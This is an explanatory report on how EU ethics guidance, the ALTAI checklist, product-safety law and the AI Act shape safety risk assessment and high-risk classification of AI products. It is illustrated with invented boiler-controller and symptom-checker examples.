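# Safety risk assessment of AI products and services under European ethics guidance and product-safety rules

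## Ethics guidelines, product-safety law and the vocabulary of risk

Safety risk assessment means finding out how a product could hurt people, judging how severe and how likely each harm is, and changing the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. Makers of boilers, lifts and medical devices in the European Union have long had to do this before selling their products. Providers of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning those who develop a system, or have one developed, and sell it under their own name, now face much the same task. Some of the questions come from ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019, while the method comes mostly from product safety. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires the assessment for systems it classes as high-risk. After a postponement in 2026, this requirement begins in December 2027.

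### The 2019 guidelines

The European Commission set up the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. The group published a first draft of its guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The Commission's summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), lists seven requirements. People should be able to oversee AI systems, and someone should be accountable for them. The systems should be technically robust and safe, protect privacy and handle data properly, be transparent, treat people fairly and without discrimination, and benefit society and the environment. Safety in the ordinary sense falls mainly under the requirement called "technical robustness and safety", where the group wanted systems to be resilient, secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.

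The guidelines are not legally binding, as FERMA, the federation of European risk managers' associations, pointed out when they appeared. FERMA added that they might shape later legislation. The guidelines came with an assessment list, which organisations tried out between June and December 2019. In July 2020 the expert group issued the final version as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a voluntary checklist that developers and users of AI can apply to their own systems.

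Terms like "reliable" and "secure" also don't specify how reliable or secure a system must be, or who has to show that it is. Product-safety law has had to settle those questions for physical goods, and most of what the EU now expects of AI follows from how it settled them.

### How EU product law works

A Council resolution of 7 May 1985 introduced the design that officials still call the "new approach". The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation 2016/426* (2016), the law on gas appliances, explains that legislation sets only essential requirements, which are results that a product must achieve. Two standards bodies, CEN and Cenelec, supply the technical detail. Once the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, has listed one of their standards, a maker who follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take the product to meet the requirements that the standard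 covers. A maker may choose another technical solution but must then show that it works.

Under the annexes to *Regulation (EU) 2016/426*, for example, a company that builds boilers must analyse the risks that apply to its appliance and design it accordingly, considering reasonably foreseeable uses as well as the intended one. It must first remove or reduce dangers through the design itself as far as possible, then add protective devices against those it cannot remove, and only then warn users about the rest. The risk analysis goes into a technical file. For the conformity assessment, a notified body (an outside organisation that a member state has authorised for such work) examines the file and a specimen boiler and issues a certificate valid for at most ten years. The company then signs a declaration, puts the CE marking on each boiler and keeps the papers for ten years. Other product laws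 let makers of less dangerous products carry out the conformity assessment without a notified body.

Market surveillance authorities in each country check goods already in shops and homes and can order their withdrawal. A producer who learns that a product is dangerous must tell them immediately. The usual reference for interpreting the rules is the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), which is not binding but is key to understanding them, as the accountancy body ICAEW (2022) notes. The framework may soon change. The Commission has grouped its reviews of the general laws on products, standards and market surveillance under the name "European product act", according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In March the European Commission (2026) expected to make its proposals in the third quarter of the year.

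Essential requirements are deliberately broad. For example, gas appliances must be designed so that the failure of a safety, controlling or regulating device does not lead to an unsafe situation, whether that device is a brass valve or a neural network.

### One boiler, four terms

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The system is meant to save energy, but if it fails, the appliance may produce carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas without colour or smell.

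Suppose that the system controls a boiler by reading sensors and setting the ratio of gas to air. The composition of mains gas varies, and one night the boiler receives a blend unlike any in the controller's training data. The controller lets in too little air, so the gas burns incompletely and produces carbon monoxide. Because the flue is partly blocked, the fumes flow back indoors and reach a bedroom, where they make a sleeping person seriously ill.

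Safety engineers describe this chain with a small fixed vocabulary, most of which goes back to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a 2014 document from the two main international standards organisations. It reappears in the draft European standard on risk management for AI, dated May 2026 and available from iTeh Standards as *AI Risk Management*:

- A **hazard** is a potential source of harm. Here it is the carbon monoxide.
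- A **hazardous situation** is any circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. It arises when the gas reaches the occupied bedroom.
- **Harm** is injury or damage to health: the poisoning.
- **Risk** is the combination of the probability that the harm occurs and the severity of that harm.

The whole sequence, from the unfamiliar gas to the sick sleeper, is a harm scenario, and the controller's mistake is one event within it. Newcomers tend to record the mistake as the hazard. But the same carbon monoxide can reach the bedroom by routes that involve no software, and an assessor who starts from the software will miss them. Even specialists are not entirely consistent in how they use the term. One note in the draft standard allows a cyber threat to be the cause of a hazard, and the next allows it to be a hazard.

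Another note explains that the probability in the definition of risk includes a person's exposure to the hazardous situation and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Some invented figures show why this matters. Say that the controller sets a dangerous mixture once in 1,000 years of boiler operation, that fumes reach a room in one such case out of 50, that someone is in the room half the time, and that the person fails to notice or escape in one case out of five. If each figure already takes account of the steps before it, the probability of poisoning is

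1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/500,000 per boiler per year.

With a million such boilers in use, that is two poisonings a year. A carbon monoxide alarm would improve the last factor but not the controller. A cut-off that stops the burner early would reduce severity, because the sleeper would wake with a headache instead of needing hospital treatment. The risk that remains after all such measures is the residual risk.

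The draft standard's only substantive departure from Guide 51 is in its definition of harm. It adds interference with fundamental rights, so a system that unlawfully discriminates causes harm even if it injures nobody. It also removes damage to property and the environment, which now counts only where it can in turn injure someone or interfere with a fundamental right. The gas regulation is broader on this point because it protects "persons, domestic animals or property". A provider whose product falls under both sets of rules therefore cannot assume that a list of harms drawn up for one will be adequate for the other.

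### What machine learning did to the older rules

A boiler maker's risk assessment assumes that the product the maker examines is the product people will use, which once seemed too obvious to state. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes how AI undermines this assumption. The report accompanied a White Paper on AI in February 2020, more than a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and is now a historical document. It started from the view that product law was technology-neutral and so already covered AI products, even though legislators had written much of it before such products existed. The problems came from what the law did not mention.

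The most direct problem was that products can change after sale. The Commission compared an ordinary software update to maintenance, but thought that an update which substantially modified a product might make it a new product, whose compliance would have to be shown again. Products that keep learning in use were harder to classify, because it may be impossible to determine their behaviour fully in advance, and the assessment made before sale can become out of date. The Commission suggested a further risk assessment whenever a product changed in important ways during its life. It cited the rail sector, where anyone who modifies a certified vehicle must already follow a set procedure.

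The 2022 Blue Guide later gave a more definite answer. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, a changed product counts as new if its performance, purpose or type has altered in a way not foreseen in the initial risk assessment, the hazard is different or the risk higher, and someone then supplies the product or puts it into service. Because unforeseen changes can make a product count as new, the maker of a learning boiler has good reason to write down at the outset what the controller may learn and within what limits.

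An autonomous, self-learning machine may make decisions that its producer did not intend and its user does not expect, and product law had no explicit rule on human oversight of such machines. The Commission was also concerned that humanoid robots used in the care of elderly people could harm mental health by causing prolonged stress, even without physical contact, and it wanted the law to cover this expressly. Under the 2026 draft guidelines on classification, psychological trauma counts as harm to health if it significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary tasks.

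AI systems' dependence on data creates dangers that are hard to find by inspecting the finished machine. The Commission gave the example of an object-detection system that may struggle in poor light if its developers tested it only in good light. Its other example was fruit-picking robots, whose algorithms already classified fruit correctly more than 90% of the time. A gap in the data could still lead such a robot to injure a person or an animal. Existing law did not explicitly address faulty data.

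Opacity matters most after an accident, because an authority will find it hard to establish who is responsible if nobody can reconstruct how a system reached a decision. The Commission raised the possibility of requiring developers to disclose design parameters and information about their datasets when accidents occur.

The report's evidence is uneven. Its cases of faulty data and misbehaving autonomous systems were hypothetical. The dangerous products it took from the EU's alert system were a children's smartwatch, which strangers could use to track or contact the child, and a car radio with security gaps that might let an intruder access the vehicle's controls. Both were security failures in connected devices and had nothing to do with machine learning. The Commission's argument about machine learning therefore rests entirely on how the technology works. The boiler example suggests that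 the argument is sound, because a controller can pass every test on the gas its developers had available and still fail on gas they did not have.

### The AI Act and its delayed start

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, asks mainly for transparency from a further group, and leaves most systems alone. A system can be high-risk because it is used for a purpose the Act lists. Examples on the European Commission's page *AI Act* include scoring exams, sorting job applications and judging creditworthiness. A system can also be high-risk if it is, or is part of, a product that EU safety law already regulates and it meets further conditions.

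The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Parliament and Council signed it on 8 July 2026, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines. For machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by 2 August 2028. Other parts of the Act kept to their schedule. The first bans have applied since February 2025, and most of the remaining rules since August 2026.

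The stated reasons for the delay included late standards and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act relies on. The legislators concluded that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs without justification. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. CEN and Cenelec missed that deadline and an extension to August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. The risk management standard is planned for 30 March 2027, which would leave providers of listed systems about eight months to work with it. Following it would give them a presumption of conformity only once its reference is published in the Official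 Journal.

Despite the postponement, the gas regulation already requires the boiler maker to do a risk analysis, which should cover a controller that can fill a bedroom with carbon monoxide. The AI Act will add attention to, in the words of the European Union's amending text, "specific risks inherent to AI systems", including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack. Providers may include these in their existing risk management. If the maker lawfully sells even one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can continue selling identical units without meeting the new high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design.

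## What the EU's ethics checklist asks about safety

Before the AI Act's risk management duties apply, providers can work through the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. ALTAI turns the seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines into questions that an organisation answers about its own system, ideally with developers, lawyers, managers and front-line staff working together. Ten of the questions, five main ones and five follow-ups, come under the heading "General Safety". The table lists them, slightly shortened, alongside the usual steps of a product risk assessment.

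| Step in a product risk assessment | Question under "General Safety" |
|---|---|
| Describe the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Did you assess the risk of malicious use, misuse or inappropriate use? (No question covers the intended purpose.) |
| Identify hazards and harm scenarios | Did you identify threats to the system (design faults, technical faults, environmental threats) and their possible consequences? |
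| Judge how severe each harm is | Did you define safety criticality levels for the consequences of faults or misuse? |
| Estimate how likely each harm is | No separate question, though "Did you define risks, risk metrics and risk levels in each use case?" may cover it |
| Set risk acceptability criteria and apply them | None |
| Reduce the risk | Did you plan fault tolerance, for example through a duplicated or parallel system? |
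| Test whether the system is dependable enough | Did you assess how far critical decisions depend on stable and reliable behaviour? Did you align testing requirements with that? |
| Judge the residual risk | None |
| Warn users | Did you inform end-users and other affected people of the risks? |
| Monitor and review | Did you set up continuous risk measurement? Do you have a way to tell when a change merits a new review? |

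The most serious gaps in the safety questions concern whether a risk is acceptable. A team can list its risks and rate their consequences without writing down what risk it would refuse to accept, or whether the risk left after its precautions is low enough. The questions also don't rank precautions, whereas the gas appliance rules put safe design first. Other parts of ALTAI help a little. The reliability questions cover tested fallback plans and outputs in which the system has low confidence, and the human oversight questions include a stop button. The "Risk Management" subsection is mostly about outside auditing, staff training, ethics boards and channels for reporting problems.

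The question on threats refers to threats to the AI system, whereas a product risk assessment starts from hazards to people. A team that takes the question literally will look for faults and may overlook harm to people when the system works as designed.

### One service, good and empty answers

In this example, adults describe their symptoms to a phone app, and a machine-learning model advises them to stay at home, see a doctor within days or go to hospital at once. The app, its maker and all the figures below are invented.

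**Risks, metrics and levels.** "Yes, we have defined the risks and consider them low" answers the first question but gives a reader nothing to check. A good answer names a use case, such as an adult at home with chest pain, and the outcome to avoid, which is that the app tells someone having a heart attack to stay there. It also gives a metric. Suppose the company runs the app on 2,000 past cases whose outcome doctors know. Of these, 200 were emergencies, and the app fails to send 6 of them to hospital, so it misses 6/200 = 3%. If the app handles 50,000 consultations a month and 1% are emergencies, the expected number of misses is

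50,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 15 a month.

Some of those fifteen people will go to hospital anyway, so this is not yet the number harmed. Still, it is far more informative than overall accuracy, because an app that never sent anyone to hospital would be right in 99% of consultations. The High-Level Expert Group on AI warns in a footnote that accuracy may be the wrong metric for some applications and suggests monitoring false negatives, which here are the missed emergencies. Finally, the company defines its levels as green below 1% missed, amber from 1% to 2% and red above 2%, which makes the app red at 3%.

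**Continuous assessment.** The answer "We monitor performance continuously" omits what the company measures and who reviews the result. When the app tells someone with chest pain to stay at home, the company could message them two days later, and it could recalculate the share of missed emergencies each month. The people who fared worst are the least likely to reply, so a careful company would also seek hospital records. To inform users of the risk, it could list on the results screen the symptoms that require an ambulance whatever the app advises, although a clause deep in the terms of service would technically also allow it to answer "yes" when asked whether it informs users.

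**Threats and consequences.** A design fault might be training data with few patients over 80, so the app misreads their symptoms. A technical fault might be an update that drops the question about chest pain on older phones. An environmental threat might be a new virus that changes what a common cough is likely to indicate. In each case, the company should trace how the threat leads to delayed treatment. It should also add a scenario without any fault, in which the app correctly advises a visit within days and the user takes this as reassurance while getting worse.

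**Misuse.** Parents will enter a child's symptoms into an app for adults. Other people will repeat the questionnaire with milder answers until they get the advice they want. Forbidding this in the terms of use is not an adequate answer. The app can at least deal with the first case by asking for the patient's age and stopping if the patient is under 18.

To set **criticality levels**, the company might have doctors sort the app's possible errors by severity, from an unnecessary appointment to a death. ALTAI doesn't specify how many levels there should be or what separates them.

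**Dependence on reliable behaviour.** This is the most obscurely worded question. For the app, it concerns whether the advice changes when it shouldn't. Testers can enter the same symptoms in a different order or with different wording and count how often the recommendation changes. They should demand more consistency for chest pain than for a mild rash, because wrong advice could do the user more harm.

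The expert group's glossary defines fault tolerance as a system's ability to keep operating properly when some of its components fail. A second copy of the model on another server protects against outages, but it will make the same medical mistakes as the first. Doctors can guard against some of those mistakes by writing a short set of fixed rules that send anyone with certain symptoms to hospital, regardless of the model's output.

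**Review after changes.** A company that answers "We retest after major updates" can decide each time what counts as major. A better answer would list the triggers in advance, such as a new model version, a new language or a reordered questionnaire, and include a commitment to rerun the 2,000 cases after each.

Claims like these need evidence. For health care, *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* suggests reports from penetration tests (simulated cyberattacks), reliability tests, predefined fail-safe rules and version-controlled records of data and models. But none of the ten questions is about whether a red rating should stop the launch, so the company could supply all of this evidence, answer every question carefully and still launch an app it has rated red.

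### Piloting, revision and current status

The 2020 list is a revision of a version trialled in 2019. During the trial, the expert group gathered comments through two questionnaires, fifty in-depth interviews with companies and a discussion on the AI Alliance, the European Commission's forum for people interested in AI policy. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment*. The official online version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the feedback into four areas: feasibility, content, structure and the relation to existing rules. In response, the group shortened the list, let users skip irrelevant questions and separated legal obligations from recommendations. It also tried to limit adjectives that are open to interpretation, although the list still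 includes the phrase "appropriate levels of stability and reliability".

The Commission does not appear to have updated or replaced the list since. In April 2025, its page still described the July 2020 version as final and mentioned no successor. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (October 2026), a training framework, also builds on the 2020 text.

### What happened when people used it

*ETAPAS and ALTAI*, a policy brief from an EU-funded project on public-sector technology, counted 26 papers on applying the list in fields from education and health to the military. Banks and infrastructure operators have also tried it. *Applying the ALTAI framework to a credit scoring algorithm for mortgages* covers an algorithm at Volksbank, and *Application of the ALTAI tool* contains operators' answers for power grids, railways and air traffic management. Most of the detailed studies involve one system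 or a few.

The best test of whether ALTAI gives consistent results is *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, August 2026), which examined a product recommender that a Norwegian platform for second-hand goods had bought. Three researchers and the platform company each completed the online questionnaire independently, after the researchers had practised on one section and compared notes. For transparency, one researcher's answers scored zero and the company's about 4. All four assessments gave technical robustness and safety a low score, but that agreement is hard to interpret because the tool has no "don't know" option and the assessors had little documentation. Even the company's senior staff could not answer some questions about the software. A low score could therefore mean that the system was fragile or that the assessor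 was guessing. Tokas and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of missing information, ambiguous questions and differing values. They recommend using ALTAI for structured discussion and advise against treating its scores as measurements.

A requirement can score poorly on the checklist and still receive no recommendations. In *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023) had the leaders of three health care pilots for older people complete the questionnaire, then discussed the results with each team in a workshop. The participants found the tool reliable and easy to use. Technical robustness and safety scored worst overall, yet two of the three pilots received no recommendations on it, while fairness received 43. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, the two lowest-scoring requirements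 for a factory assistant also received no recommendations.

The design of the online tool may explain this. According to Rajamäki and colleagues, some questions generate the recommendations, while in others the team rates its own compliance from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate"). A team can therefore give itself a low rating without receiving any advice. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, add that users cannot see how much each answer contributes to the final score. They also note that skipping the separate fundamental rights assessment, which the expert group recommends doing beforehand, has no significant effect on the result.

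Sometimes the assessment changes very little. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes a system that estimates a person's age from dental X-rays. Its developers scored it lowest on human oversight (3.66) and on societal and environmental well-being (3.75). They added a disclaimer affirming their respect for human autonomy, made some general remarks about the environment and decided that the other five requirements, including safety, needed no further changes.

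Teams building safety-critical products have found more use for the list, if they can adapt it. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied it to a driver-assistance system under development and found it largely applicable, apart from some questions on human agency and transparency. They wanted versions for different stages of a product's life, adaptations for particular industries and fewer overlapping questions. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* tried the list on a hospital tool and similarly concluded that it needs tailoring to the sector and that the experts involved need shared training. Because even large firms often struggled to apply the list to their own context, a working group of EU-funded projects has since developed a method for tailoring it, described in AI4Europe's *ALTAI assessment tailoring approach*.

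### The case against the list, and the reply

Critics object most often to how much ALTAI leaves to its users. The expert group tells them to define criticality levels but provides no severity scale or thresholds, and does not require anyone outside the organisation to check the answers. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the criticism that the list has no assessment criterion and leaves businesses to assess themselves. *Testing the applicability of a governance checklist*, a study of AI-based assessment in Italian universities, cites complaints that ALTAI does not differentiate between risks and gives organisations no way to compare themselves with their peers.

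Self-assessment also encourages flattering answers. *ETAPAS and ALTAI* reports that, according to EU projects that used ALTAI, the questions put most respondents on the defensive and many skipped some of the questions. The projects concluded that external reviewers should cross-check the results. The ETAPAS team was developing its own assessment tool, so its favourable comparison of that tool with ALTAI deserves some caution, but this complaint came from ALTAI's users.

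The expert group meant the list's questions to encourage "thoughtful reflection" and invited organisations to add or drop elements according to their sector. It gave no guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements. *How to complete ALTAI*, the instructions for the online tool, describes the results as solely a means of identifying areas for improvement.

This is a good defence of having no universal thresholds, since a 3% error rate might be excellent for a shopping recommender and terrible for the symptom checker. But the expert group could have asked each organisation to choose and justify its own threshold and say what happens if the system falls short. The list would have been just as flexible, and the app's maker would have had to explain the red rating. The lack of an outside check is easier to excuse in a voluntary exercise, as long as nobody presents the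 scores as proof of safety.

### The Fraunhofer catalog

Fraunhofer IAIS, a German applied research institute, has developed a procedure for this missing step. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, present the institute's AI Assessment Catalog, which first appeared in German in 2021. They also reject fixed thresholds, because a limit that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. The developer has to set the limits and justify them.

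The catalog covers six dimensions: reliability, safety and security, data protection, transparency, fairness, and autonomy and control. The developer first rates the need for protection in each dimension as low, medium or high, based on the damage that a malfunction or breach could cause. For fairness, for example, a system that decides on visas rates high, ordinary speech recognition rates medium, and a system that predicts machine failures rates low. If the developer justifies a low rating in writing, that dimension needs no further examination. Reliability can never rate low, because if a system's errors did not matter, it could just as well produce random outputs.

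For every dimension rated medium or high, the developer analyses the risks in more detail and sets objectives that define when the residual risk would be acceptable. The developer then sets criteria for checking whether the objectives are met, with target ranges where numbers are possible. For the invented symptom checker, reliability would surely be rated high. One criterion might be that the app misses fewer than 1% of emergencies in cases verified by doctors, and the company would have to justify the 1% figure.

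The developer next sets out measures in four groups. The app's maker might add records of older patients (data), retrain the model (the AI component), install the doctors' fixed rules (the embedding, or surrounding software) and recalculate the miss rate every month (operation). Each measure needs documentation, a test report, a process description or some combination of these. The developer then argues in writing, for each group of risks, that the measures together satisfy the criteria, and records every shortfall.

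The assessor weighs a shortfall against the need for protection and may accept it if it is within reasonable limits and the developer can plausibly show that a conflict between dimensions makes it unavoidable. The app's 3% would therefore be recorded as an unmet criterion that needs an explanation. An independent assessor can also repeat the tests instead of relying on the developer's results, which Poretschkin and colleagues say gives more assurance.

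The procedure still depends on judgement. A company could argue for a lenient target, but it would have to do so in writing, where an assessor can object. The catalog is also narrower than a full product risk assessment. It concentrates on risks specific to AI and leaves out safety risks that exist even when the AI application works without error, such as a user taking correct advice as reassurance. It is meant to supplement existing safety assessments.

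### FAIR Forward's assessments

FAIR Forward, an initiative of the German development ministry (BMZ), puts more weight on who takes part. BMZ's *Ethical crash test for AI?* describes how the initiative worked with the organisation Eticas and with AI inclusion experts and project partners from sub-Saharan Africa, Asia and the Pacific. They wrote guides for qualitative and quantitative analysis based on UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics, and tried the guides on seven projects in areas including climate adaptation, agriculture and public services.

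BMZ illustrates the steps with GhanaBot, a fictional chatbot that answers citizens' questions about public services. In a scoping call, the assessors and the project team establish what the bot is for, who will use it and what data it relies on, and note possible risks. The "deep dive" that follows examines those risks in discussions with local language-technology experts, service providers and citizens who might use the bot. The final report turns the resulting recommendations into specific actions.

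These conversations can reveal problems that developers would otherwise miss. The inclusion expert Josia Paska Darmawan says the assessment helped keep a project mapping carbon-rich forests in Indonesia in line with the principle of free, prior and informed consent. The method requires auditing skills and local knowledge, including that of the people affected, and BMZ stresses that one assessment is not enough and cannot guarantee freedom from harm. All seven pilots involved discriminative AI, which sorts or predicts rather than generating text or images. BMZ said the method would need adapting for generative AI and for health care, so the maker of the symptom checker could not use it unchanged.

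## Deciding which AI systems need a full assessment

The AI Act's risk management duties apply only to high-risk systems, so a provider has to classify its system first. Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk class. The product route covers regulated products and their safety components, and the list route covers the sensitive uses in Annex III. The draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026 are the most detailed guide to both routes. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

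The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Arendt. Another firm, Mayer Brown (2026), still described them as a draft on 30 July, ten days after the Commission adopted its final guidelines on transparency. The Commission does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The draft is already partly out of date because much of it depends on the definition of "safety component", which the legislators amended in July.

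A provider can work through Article 6 as a series of questions:

1. Is it an AI system, meaning one that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions? If not, the Act does not apply.
2. Does one of the product laws in Annex I of the Act cover the system, or a product it belongs to? If not, go to question 5.
3. If the system is only part of a product, is it a safety component? If not, go to question 5.
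4. Does the product law require an outside body to assess the product? If so, the system is high-risk.
5. Does Annex III list the intended use? If not, the system is not high-risk.
6. Does the system profile people? If so, it is high-risk.
7. Does one of four exemptions apply? If not, the system is high-risk.

Several answers depend on the intended purpose, which the provider defines. The European Commission looks for it in everything the provider publishes, including advertising. Suppose a company sells a general-purpose chatbot and shows it ranking job applicants in a promotional video, but forbids recruitment in its terms of service. The Commission would still treat recruitment as an intended use, because the company promotes it. If the company never mentions recruitment but presents the chatbot as suitable for practically anything, the Commission will also treat foreseeable high-risk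 uses as intended. An employer who turns someone else's chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants can become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

### What counts as a safety component

Annex I covers toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices, radio equipment and cars, among other products. A component of one of these products is a safety component if it meets either of two criteria.

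One test is whether the AI system has a safety function. The European Commission's examples include a camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near and a system that shuts equipment down when gas builds up. Software that predicts when a safety-related part will wear out may also qualify. The evidence comes mostly from what the provider has written about the system's purpose.

The other test is whether the component's failure or malfunction would endanger people or property, whatever the component's purpose. For example, a lift maker could use AI to close the doors efficiently, but a malfunction could close them on a passenger and cause injury. The evidence for this test is the system's architecture and the ways it can fail. The Commission counts wrong outputs, late responses, gradual loss of performance and complete outages as failures, including those caused by unexpected input.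 The danger must be more than theoretical.

The original Act did not define "safety function". According to the European Union's amending regulation, this risked classifying more systems as high-risk than their dangers justified. Since July 2026, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control are also not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

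The new definition may change little in practice. The Commission's draft had already interpreted the old one in almost the same terms, and the dangerous-failure test remains. The wording leaves some doubt about property, because the definition mentions "persons or property" but the exception mentions only "health and safety". If an optimising system could flood an empty cellar but not hurt anyone, a provider could argue either way.

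### Gas combustion and heating schedules

The Commission contrasts the combustion optimiser from the boiler example with an AI system that sets heating times according to the household's habits.

The combustion system has no safety function, because its purpose is efficiency. However, if the appliance's design allows an AI failure to produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire, the system meets the dangerous-failure test. The amended Act excludes systems for performance optimisation, but an exception to that exclusion brings this one back within scope. Gas appliances also need an outside assessment, so the answer to question 4 is yes and the system is high-risk.

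The reference to design matters because the maker could add a conventional limiter that keeps enough air flowing whatever the AI commands. If the AI's failure could then no longer produce a dangerous mixture, the maker could argue that the AI is not a safety component. The Commission does not discuss this case, but its reasoning seems to allow that argument. The maker would still have to show under the gas rules that the limiter works.

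The heating scheduler also has no safety function, and the Commission assumes that its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills, so it is not a safety component. That assumption is reasonable for most homes, but a scheduler that turns the heating off during a hard frost could seriously harm a frail person living alone. The Commission accepts that a smart thermostat is a safety component if its failure could endanger health, and elsewhere mentions foreseeable use by children and vulnerable people. A provider therefore needs a small risk assessment to find out whether the Act requires a full one.

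A wireless thermostat might not be high-risk even if it could seriously harm someone by leaving their house cold. Under the EU's radio equipment law, which covers wireless devices, a maker can check safety without an outside body. Some devices need an outside assessment for other reasons, such as their use of the radio spectrum, but under the 2026 amendment that assessment no longer counts if the reasons are unrelated to health and safety. A thermostat covered only by the radio law would therefore appear to fail question 4.

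The maker's choice of assessment procedure does not affect whether an AI system is classed as high-risk. Some laws, including the one on toys, let a maker assess certain products itself if it follows harmonised standards, and otherwise require an outside body to assess them. The Commission treats an AI safety component in such a toy as high-risk whichever procedure the maker uses.

### Listed uses and their exemptions

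Annex III covers eight areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists as biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; access to essential services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Working in one of these areas does not by itself make a system high-risk, because the Act lists particular uses within each. In employment, for example, the list includes software that ranks job applicants but not software that books interview rooms.

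A provider can exempt a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk and does one of four limited jobs. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* summarises them. In recruitment, they might look like this:

- A narrow procedural task: the system copies details from CVs into a standard form.
- Improving completed human work: it corrects the grammar in an assessment that a recruiter has written.
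- Detecting patterns in past decisions: it points out that some scores depart from the company's usual practice, and a person reviews them.
- Preparatory work: it translates applications before a recruiter reads them.

None of the exemptions applies if the system profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things like their work performance, health or finances. A tool that predicts which applicants will do well is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter makes every decision.

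Splitting a system into small parts does not take it out of the high-risk class either. Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that the exemptions do not cover parts of a larger system that jointly influence a decision. The law firm Freshfields says the same applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions. Only parts that are separable and do purely procedural or preparatory work can stay outside the high-risk class.

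The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies for an exemption. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

### Who checks the result

The answer depends on the route by which the system became high-risk.

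| System | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| AI combustion control in a gas boiler | A notified body, under the gas appliance rules |
| AI safety component in a toy | The maker if it follows all the necessary standards, otherwise a notified body |
| Software that ranks job applicants | The provider |
| Remote face recognition | The provider if it follows the relevant standards in full, otherwise a notified body |
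| Heating scheduler | Nobody under the AI Act's high-risk rules; the maker under product law |

For regulated products, the AI Act's requirements become part of the existing conformity assessment. Notified bodies that already check such products can also assess the AI if they have shown the necessary competence and independence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Where product law allows self-assessment, a maker can use that option only if it also follows harmonised standards, or specifications the Commission has adopted in their place, that cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. CEN and Cenelec are still developing most of these standards.

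Among systems that count as high-risk because their use is on the list, only biometric systems can require assessment by an outside body. A company that sells software for scoring exams or judging creditworthiness decides for itself whether its system is high-risk, whether an exemption applies and whether the system meets the requirements. Market surveillance authorities can challenge all three decisions and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid its duties, but they usually learn of a mistake only after people have started using the system.

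The symptom checker from the previous section would probably be high-risk by both routes, as a medical device that a notified body must assess and as a tool for emergency patient triage. When both routes apply, the amended Act requires the provider to follow the procedure in the product law, so an outside body would check the app.

### What covers the remaining systems

A system outside the high-risk class may still need a risk analysis under a product law, such as the law on gas appliances or radio equipment. The General Product Safety Regulation has also required a risk analysis since 13 December 2024 for consumer products with no EU safety law of their own.

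Under Article 9 of that regulation, a manufacturer must carry out an internal risk analysis before selling a product and keep technical documentation for ten years. Where the possible risks warrant it, the documentation must describe them and the measures taken against them. No outside body has to approve the analysis. Article 6 lists what to consider, including the product's effect on other products, its likely users, its protection against hacking and, where relevant, its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". A manufacturer whose product adapts to its owner therefore has to consider what the product might learn to do as well as how it behaves in the factory.

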